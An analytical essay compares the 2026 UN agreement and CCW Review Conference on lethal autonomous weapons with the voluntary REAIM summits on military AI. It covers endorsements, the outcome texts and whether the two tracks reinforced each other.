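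On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In 2024, delegations had still disagreed over whether they needed a definition at all. They had not agreed to turn the text into law, and that decision passed to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

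### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to Geneva with a proposal to launch negotiations. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

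Russia delayed the opening day by objecting to the agenda, as it had in March 2022. The United States then proposed to spend five years discussing optional guidelines. Delegates negotiated through Friday night and announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. The compromise gave them two years instead of five and allowed them to propose either binding or voluntary rules, NPR reported. According to ABC News, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

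Accounts name different countries as having prevented a stronger result. Stanciuc (2026) says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both accounts can be true, since an objection from either country would have been enough. If all 98 supporters of a binding instrument belonged to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its members and would have had enough votes under the two-thirds rule that Rosert proposed in 2021.

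Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. Negotiators said it proved the UN's disarmament process could still function. But the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states would be talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons "enable atrocities".

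Some critics overstate what a treaty would have covered. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but also notes that people still control those weapons remotely. An agreement on autonomous weapons would leave most such attacks to the existing law of war. The critics' stronger argument is that armed forces can develop and deploy new systems well before 2028.

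The Swiss description is accurate but incomplete. Under the 2023 mandate the GGE could only formulate elements of an instrument, and CCW members have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But they have not decided whether it will be binding, and any one of them can still block it. These two conditions had held up the talks since 2021.

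## How did the two conferences differ from the REAIM summits on military AI, and did they help each other?

Costa Rica and Austria, which hosted the two conferences, wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the REAIM summits produced voluntary texts on military AI in general. Several governments, including Costa Rica and Austria, worked on both, and some that endorsed a voluntary text went on to press for a treaty. It is harder to show that either effort helped the other.

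### The Call to Action and the US declaration

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, which called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. By September 2022, Dutch officials had separated the summit from that issue. In a call for proposals, the Government of the Netherlands' *CFP REAIM 2023* (2022), they wrote that concerns about autonomous weapons belonged in "the appropriate fora" and that the summit would take up "the broader topic of the military applications of AI".

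About 2,000 people came to The Hague in February 2023 for the REAIM summit, co-hosted by South Korea. Researchers, campaigners and companies held public panels over two days, and representatives of 80 states met privately on the second day, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers did not invite Russia.

The summit produced a 25-point Call to Action, which does not contain the word "weapon" (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers agreed to work to ensure that people "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They stressed human oversight, sound data and training, and they invited states to write national strategies and share good practice. They also warned that armed forces that adopt AI too slowly may fall behind, while those that adopt it without enough testing may cause "inadvertent harm".

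The Netherlands listed 57 endorsing states, including the United States and China. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Austria, India and South Africa were not on the list. Neither was Brazil, which took part in the Costa Rica conference a week later.

On the day the summit closed, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration and the summit's text don't mention each other, and the declaration is more specific. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the November 2023 version, which has ten measures, down from twelve in the February draft. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.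 Under these measures, states should take steps such as legal reviews and have senior officials oversee the development of high-consequence systems. They should also define what each system is for, test it for that use throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

Outsiders would struggle to check compliance with the declaration, because under it states should make their methods and data auditable only by their own defence personnel. The declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024.

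### The three outcomes compared

| | Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Belén Communiqué, 2023 | Vienna chair's summary, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons |
| Legal aim | None; national policies and shared practice | A treaty with prohibitions and regulations | An international legal instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| View of existing law | States should follow it; no call for new law | It needs new prohibitions and regulations | It applies, but states should add explicit rules |
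| Human control | Responsibility, accountability and "human oversight" | "Meaningful human control" | "The human element in the use of force" |
| Participants | 80 states at the government meeting, plus companies, academics and campaigners | 29 states from the region, 13 observer states, campaigners | 144 states, plus experts and campaigners |
| Endorsers | 57 states | 33 states by most accounts | 32 states by August 2024 |
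| Next step | More dialogue, a second summit and a Global Commission | Regional cooperation to promote negotiations | Urgent work towards an instrument; summary sent to the UN |

The positions on existing law are compatible, since a government can follow the law while trying to change it. The texts differ in that a state that considers present law sufficient can endorse the Call to Action without conceding anything. The treaty conferences were also more open to their main opponent, Russia, which observed in Costa Rica and spoke in Vienna.

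### One attack under both sets of rules

Suppose an army uses software to search drone footage for enemy armour. The software recommends attacking a valley. An officer accepts and launches a munition that will find and strike armoured vehicles there without further instruction.

Only the voluntary texts cover the software, because the treaty would not apply to a system that leaves the decision to attack to a person. Under the Call to Action, the officer should understand the software's limitations. Under the US declaration, the army should also train the officer to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Both approaches cover the munition. Under the US declaration, the army should test it and take steps to ensure its lawful use, while a treaty along Austria's lines would require the army to limit the munition's targets, area and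 time in the air.

Suppose the footage is a day old and families fleeing the fighting have since camped beside the vehicles. The munition could work as designed, stay within its limits and still kill them. Under Austria's proposal, operators would assess the place of use and might catch the mistake, but it began with the software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not regulate.

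If the army set the same munition to hunt soldiers instead of vehicles, the ICRC's proposed prohibition would rule that out, but nothing in the voluntary Call to Action or US declaration would.

### Do voluntary texts legitimise the weapons and delay a treaty?

Campaigners objected to both texts immediately. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) points out that the United States had gone further in Geneva, where it and five allies had accepted in writing that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited and others regulated. The declaration does neither. The campaign also complained that the Dutch and American governments released their texts at the closing ceremony, which left participants no chance to discuss them.

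The two Human Rights Watch staff members argued in Just Security that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". They added that both texts, by accepting continued development, "could facilitate even greater investments" in autonomous weapons.

The REAIM summits had a commercial side. In The Hague, companies showed their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". In Seoul, Korean companies used an exhibition in the hotel lobby "to promote their products and technologies", according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The companies evidently saw a chance to sell, but this doesn't show that armies bought more weapons because of the summits.

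The evidence that voluntary rules compete with a treaty is stronger. In March 2023, three weeks after the Hague summit, the United States and four allies gave the GGE a proposal that Klare describes as drawing heavily on the political declaration. The proposal would make using an autonomous weapon lawful if the state had taken effective measures to prevent violations of humanitarian law. In November 2026 the United States again offered optional guidelines in place of negotiations. But the declaration draws on an older Pentagon directive, so American diplomats might have proposed much the same without any summit. The Geneva talks had also stalled before the first REAIM text existed.

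### What REAIM offers that a treaty would not

A separate forum for other kinds of military AI keeps the treaty talks from having to cover everything. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that screens personnel for promotion, which could be biased by race or sex but would not be covered by a treaty on autonomous weapons. SIPRI warns that adding other kinds of military AI to the Geneva talks might reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the group "back to square one".

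REAIM also brought in companies, which matters because most AI development is civilian. The GGE has been less welcoming to outsiders, and some states have tried to exclude campaigners from its sessions. SIPRI adds that the comparison may be unfair, since REAIM has no authority to make law. Governments can be more relaxed about who attends talks that will not bind them.

The most practical argument is speed, since a defence ministry can order a legal review or a training course without waiting for a treaty. But it's hard to tell whether ministries have done so because of REAIM. No REAIM text obliges a state to report what it has changed, so a government that reformed its procedures can look the same as one that only signed. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that the second summit's text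 will achieve little unless countries commit resources to it.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024, with more than 90 states represented. Klare and Liang (2024) reported in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that 61 endorsed its Blueprint for Action, but 30, including China, did not. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that officials described the Blueprint as more action-oriented than the Call to Action. The Blueprint's endorsers called for national standards, legislation where appropriate, and safeguards against malfunctions and bias.

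Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has more practical detail than those of the first two summits. REAIM invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents, name an official responsible for military AI and consider crisis-communication arrangements. Software that advises on decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

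The text won less support than its predecessors. By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed it. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. It was the first REAIM outcome that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

RSIS also notes that governments left out three of the five core recommendations from the Global Commission that the Dutch had announced in The Hague. One of the three was a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. So even REAIM's own advisers thought voluntary commitments were not enough for every subject.

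It is much harder now than in 2023 to argue, as supporters of voluntary texts often have, that such texts attract more states than a treaty could. The argument was plausible when Washington and Beijing endorsed the same document, but the voluntary texts no longer have the backing of the two countries, which are the largest military powers. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, well above the 61 that endorsed the Blueprint at REAIM's peak. The figures are not directly comparable, because supporting a treaty in principle is easier than accepting its final wording.

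REAIM's loss of momentum does not necessarily improve the prospects for a treaty. RSIS links it to the A Coruña summit's delay from 2025 and to worsening US relations with China and Europe, including over Greenland. Those quarrels would also hamper treaty negotiations, and a government that will not endorse a list of voluntary practices seems unlikely to accept binding limits. China may be a partial exception, since it declined to endorse the texts in Seoul and A Coruña but told the UN in 2024 that it wanted to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

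### Would a treaty without the main military powers change much?

SIPRI doubts it, as do many of the governments that prefer to keep the talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch names ten countries that are investing heavily in autonomous weapons: Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. If all ten stayed out, a treaty would bind few of the states most likely to build the weapons.

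Advocates reply that earlier bans, such as the one on cluster munitions, had an effect without the great powers. A treaty could work partly through its members' choices as buyers and allies. If enough governments refused to buy a type of weapon, its makers would lose customers, and armies outside the treaty would have to plan joint operations with partners that could not use it. This is reasonable to expect for expensive systems sold between governments, but less so for cheap drones that a country at war can assemble itself.

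Since A Coruña, the same objection also applies to REAIM. Only four of the ten countries (Australia, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom) are on Spain's list of endorsers. A treaty cannot count on any of the ten, but endorsement does not oblige those four to do anything. The choice is between a binding rule for fewer of the relevant states and a non-binding one for slightly more of them.

### Did the two efforts help each other?

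Some of the treaty's leading supporters also took part in the voluntary REAIM work. In June 2024 Costa Rica and Chile co-hosted a workshop in Santiago with South Korea and the Netherlands to prepare for the Seoul summit. An official press release carried by PublicNow (2024) lists officials from 14 countries of the region, all of which had attended the Costa Rica conference. However, Costa Rica is not on Spain's 2026 list of endorsing states, which includes only Chile, Ecuador and Panama from the region's 33 states.

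Austria moved in the other direction. It had not endorsed the Call to Action, but it endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Belgium, Ireland and Panama also endorsed *Pathways to Action*. In November 2026 these four were among the seven states that proposed opening treaty negotiations in Geneva, so they were evidently still interested in a binding text after endorsing a voluntary one.

Klare's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* (2024) calls two meetings held in spring 2024 "dueling assemblies". The United States gathered supporters of its declaration at the University of Maryland on 19–20 March, and Austria opened the Vienna conference less than six weeks later. But Austria was also due to help chair the working groups planned in Maryland, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The meetings' aims differed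 more than they conflicted. An American official told Klare that the Maryland group would share lessons on carrying out the declaration, whereas Kmentt wanted Vienna to prompt submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report.

The Netherlands played the most prominent part in both efforts. It hosted the first REAIM summit, and the GGE's chair was Dutch. With South Korea, it also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which took REAIM's ideas to states that had not attended the summits. Having one foreign ministry involved in both sets of talks made coordination easier, but it doesn't show that REAIM shaped the draft in Geneva.

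In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard argues that "ban or bust" misdescribes how governments think. He and a SIPRI colleague found policymakers weighing treaties, political commitments and continued dialogue. Some saw a non-binding text as a step towards law, while others feared that a modest agreement would use up the chance for a stronger one. Blanchard concedes that a franker debate might reveal more agreement or more disagreement. His argument explains why a state like Austria would work on both a treaty and the REAIM summits, but it doesn't show whether work on one improved the other.

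There is little direct evidence that the conferences and the REAIM summits influenced each other. Costa Rica had planned its conference before the summit in The Hague, and the delegates in Costa Rica took no position on "responsible AI". Three years later, the governments at A Coruña described REAIM as a place to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". They noted the GGE's work and the two resolutions on military AI, but not the Belén or Vienna conferences or the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The clearest case of wording passing between the voluntary and treaty talks is the American-led proposal of March 2023, which was meant as an alternative to a treaty. Showing that REAIM helped the treaty effort would require comparable evidence of movement towards a treaty, such as a negotiator's account of a REAIM discussion that changed a government's position in Geneva.
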